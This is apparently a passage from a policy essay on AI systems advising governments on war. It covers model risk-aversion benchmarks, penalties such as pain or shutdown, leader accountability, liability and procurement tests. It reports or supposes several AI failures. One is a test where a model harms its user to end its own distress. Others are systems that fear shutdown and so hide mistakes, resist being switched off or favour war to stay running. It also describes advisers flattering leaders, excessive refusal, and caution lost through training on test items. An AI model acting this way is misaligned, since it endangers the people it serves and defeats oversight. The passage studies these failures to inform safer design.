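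Keeping the risk limit secret would help only for a while, because a rival could find it by making small demands and watching the response. Stationing troops on the island would work better, because it makes the island harder to seize and doesn't threaten anyone's cities. The government could also let a human leader approve risks above the limit. That would restore some deterrence but also bring back the leader's private reasons for taking risks.

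Buyers may find that the models on sale are either too bold or too timid. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models choices between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. Many newer models chose whichever option had the higher average payoff. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to choose so often that Mikaelson and colleagues worry that models are moving towards the two extremes. A system that refuses to answer during a crisis may be useless to the people relying on it.

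Mikaelson and colleagues also found that models were usually inconsistent in their caution, and small changes in wording changed their choices. The models were much steadier when the text attached a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, to a bad result. The researchers think some models treat such a consequence as a line they must not cross. Designers might therefore get more reliable caution by describing exactly what happens at each level of escalation than by asking for prudence in general.

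### Giving the system something to lose

Designers might also imitate a leader's fear by telling the system that it will suffer a penalty if its advice leads to disaster. This would work only if the threat changed the model's choices, and researchers have tested for such an effect by telling models that certain choices would cause them pain.

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, asked models to score as many points as possible in a simple game. They then told the models that the highest-scoring option would cause them pain, or that a lower-scoring one would give them pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models each gave up points in at least one version of the game once the pain or pleasure was strong enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*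 (2026) reports that a small Gemma model also almost never chose the painful option, at intensities from "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

A model that avoids all pain equally has the same fault as the system with capped penalties. If its designers attached mild pain to a border clash and extreme pain to a nuclear war, it would try as hard to avoid the clash as the war.

More ordinary stakes than pain can also make models more careful. In one experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues had models gamble with tokens, then told them that their final token count would determine a real consequence, such as how many processors the model or another AI would receive, or how much money a person would get. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 were towards caution. Claude Opus 5 responded to every consequence that would affect it, while GPT-5.6 did not respond to any consequence.

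In these experiments the models only read about the consequences. Some researchers have tried to produce a state resembling pain by altering a model's internal activity. *The Pain Axis* (2026) does this to three Qwen models and offers them a button that ends the state, while making the alternatives to the button increasingly valuable. It concludes that models act on such states, and *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) concludes that models do not report them. Both could be right, since a system might act on a state without reporting it.

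One test in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* offers an AI system relief from distress if it deletes the photos of its user's children. That bargain should worry a defence ministry, because a system that would harm its user to end its own distress might also recommend a strike to end a tense crisis. If the system could really suffer, its designers would also be creating suffering on purpose.

Using shutdown as the penalty could give the system the same motives as an endangered leader. Companies replace their AI models often, so a system that wants to keep running faces a high risk of shutdown (q in the earlier model) even in peacetime. If the owner keeps the system only after a victory, a war that is bad for the country may be the system's best chance to keep running.

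Designers could avoid this by ensuring that peace never brings the penalty. With q = 0, the private term is −K(1 − p), which can never make war more attractive. With K = 4, as before, the system would need a 62.5 per cent chance of victory to recommend war, compared with 55 per cent for a decider with no stake.

But a fixed penalty would still encourage gambling for resurrection once a war was going badly. The penalty would have to grow with the damage, so that settling early always brought a smaller penalty than a later and heavier defeat. Designers can do this more easily than the voters in Downs and Rocke's account, because a numerical penalty can keep rising.

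A system that fears shutdown also has a reason to hide its mistakes and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Both would be dangerous during a false alarm, when people most need to stop it.

Forethought prefers rewards to threats. It proposes paying AI systems and letting them spend the money, subject to some vetting, so that a system would lose future income by rebelling. A system with the degree of risk aversion Forethought uses as an example would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. A payment like this might stop a disloyal system from starting a war for its own purposes, but it would do nothing to stop a war that the system's owner wants.

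### Keeping the stake with people

Leaders already have a personal stake in decisions about war, so a government may not need to give a machine one. It could instead make sure that using AI does not weaken the leader's stake. The 2025 policy report that Erskine prepared at the Australian National University recommends stating explicitly that responsibility for using force remains with political and military leaders and the legislature, whatever the software advised. It also recommends designing the software so that nobody mistakes it for a responsible agent, and having it remind users of its limits and their responsibility.

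A leader could be required to sign a statement before ordering an attack. The statement would set out the forecast, the main reasons to doubt it and the reasons for going ahead. Like Fisher's proposal, this would make the leader act in person, but it would demand far less.

In the earlier model, the secure leader who hoped to blame the AI would have stayed out of the war only if the expected chance of punishment after a defeat had been above 87.5 per cent. A signature would have to raise the expected chance above that level by convincing the leader that blaming the software will not work. It would not restrain a leader who controls the courts and the press.

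A leader's signature also means little if the leader has no time to think before signing. In the same policy report, Renic wants governments to find the points in a chain of decisions where people can no longer reason about what they are doing or intervene. He suggests virtual-reality exercises that vary how much time people have to decide and show when their decisions get worse.

An inquiry may be unable to reconstruct how a model reached its answer, so it would need a full record of the model version, its instructions, the intelligence it received and every answer it gave. Keeping only the final answer would be misleading, because officials could repeat a question until they got the reply they wanted. If a model has a one-in-five chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time it is asked, officials who ask five times have about a two-in-three chance of getting that recommendation at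 least once.

In a brief for Erskine's report, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks writes that if an AI error leads a state to use force, the state will probably have broken international law unless it made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or had another recognized legal excuse. The error might come from poor training, data that another state has corrupted, or an unexpected interaction between two countries' systems.

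Much then depends on what counts as reasonable. In the example of the prime minister who attacked a neighbour because a system forecast an 85 per cent chance of invasion, the neighbour's army was only on exercise. The government would have a better defence if it had tested the system, protected its data and looked for other evidence than if it had bought the software and trusted it. Because this area of law is still undeveloped, Deeks wants governments to say publicly what standard of care they accept. Deeks also recommends open reviews after errors, modelled on existing reviews of civilian casualties, and advises against replacing people with machines that are no more accurate, because adversaries may forgive a human error more readily.

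This kind of liability falls on the state, so taxpayers would pay any compensation required by a court or settlement, and the leader might have retired by then. A government could add personal penalties, but the records of leaders suggest that the risk of removal by regular means restrains them better than the threat of a worse fate. A signed order and a preserved forecast would help voters and legislators remove a reckless leader peacefully, while the threat of a long prison sentence might encourage that leader to gamble on victory.

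Officials also need to know enough about a system to be answerable for trusting it. Sarah Logan, who studies intelligence analysis, writes in the same collection of briefs that private companies hold most of the data behind large language models and have little commercial reason to share it with intelligence agencies. An agency that buys a model therefore cannot easily check whether its sources are credible or whether an outsider has interfered with them. The training text is also mostly English text from the internet, which Logan thinks limits the models' ability to support decisions about going to war in an ethical and accountable way. She recommends common purchasing rules and oversight for every generative AI tool used in a chain of decisions, and a place for agencies to try the tools before buying them. Deeks would use contracts to require suppliers to reveal their data, training methods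 and known limitations.

Several contributors want a permanent body to do this work. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams suggest an independent regulator to check risk assessments, starting from the way other hazardous technologies, such as nuclear power, are controlled. Mitja Sienknecht proposes a board of technical, legal, political and ethical experts to advise those deciding on force, so that people remain responsible for what a machine contributes. A board might also give a leader another group to blame. It would strengthen the leader's stake only if the law made clear that the board only advises the leader, who makes the decision.

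Legislative consent spreads responsibility more usefully, because legislators face voters themselves. It is also the closest of these measures to Kant's remedy. To give informed consent to war, legislators would need to see the system's forecast, its record of accuracy and the other answers it gave, in a closed session if necessary. It would not be enough for the government to show them only the most alarming figure.

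The AI researcher Osonde Osoba warns in Erskine's report that slow reviews could weaken deterrence by delaying a country's response. Automated missile defences cannot wait for a legislature to vote. The legislature could approve rules for these systems beforehand, including where they may operate and what they may fire at, and require a new vote before any attack on another country's territory.

### Tests a buyer could require

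A government can test a system before buying it, whatever the supplier promises. The most useful tests present several versions of the same crisis that differ in one respect. They should cover the conditions that have led human leaders or AI models to take reckless risks.

| Test | What differs between versions | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Losing position | Whether the text describes the same outcomes as losses or as gains | The system takes bigger risks when it reads about losses |
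| Deadline | Whether the crisis has a known end date | The advice becomes more dangerous near the end, although the dangers have not changed |
| False alarm | How many independent sensors report an attack, and whether the attack is real | The system treats one faulty sensor as proof, or dismisses a real attack |
| Leader in domestic trouble | Whether the briefing mentions an election the leader is likely to lose, or a suspected coup | The forecast or the recommendation changes |

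GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games suggests that the deadline test should include a version in which the system is losing on the last turn. The buyer should also check that the options include surrender and negotiation, and that the scoring counts deaths on both sides.

The buyer could begin the false-alarm test with a warning like the one Petrov received in 1983. Later versions should differ from it, because any model will have been trained on accounts of that incident. A good system would recommend checking the warning against a different kind of sensor and estimate how long the country could safely wait. Including some scenarios with real attacks would prevent a supplier from passing with a system that dismisses every alarm.

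The test with a leader in trouble checks whether the adviser shifts its forecast to please the leader. In the earlier example, the shift was six percentage points. If the system's estimates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across repeated runs, a tester who runs each version about 44 times would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. The tester should also try a leader who dreads war, to catch flattery in the other direction.

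A buyer would also need to test the system for excessive caution. In a simulation, a rival would seize one small piece of territory after another, and the system would advise on how to respond each time. If it always recommended doing nothing, a real rival could take territory in the same way.

For tests that have no correct answer, Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the order of the options, changing which country the system is advising and checking whether the options leave out answers the system would otherwise give. Testers should also test the finished product, because a ministry's own instructions, documents and software tools can make a system behave differently from the model inside it. Jensen and colleagues do not say how much consistency is enough, so the buyer would have to decide that before seeing the results.

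Suppliers of military AI should not know in advance the questions used to test its caution. Dhoot and colleagues found that models trained directly on examples from a test of risk aversion could lose their caution when the answer options were no longer listed. These models often answered in the style of their training examples and staked the whole budget on a gamble. A military system trained to pass a multiple-choice test could fail in the same way when an officer asks it an open question.

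The size of the stakes is harder to reproduce, because no test can put a real city at risk. Mikaelson and colleagues varied a gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 went from neutral to mildly cautious, accepting a sure payment about 8 per cent below the average payoff of the largest gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 10 per cent below the average for the smallest gamble and 24 per cent below for the largest. Two smaller models hardly changed. The models' caution at low stakes therefore did not reliably predict their caution at high stakes. A buyer can at least vary the stakes as widely as possible and repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

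A leader in domestic trouble has the least reason to test an AI adviser for bias in the leader's favour. The legislature or an independent regulator would therefore have to require the test, and would need the power to stop the purchase if the system failed it.
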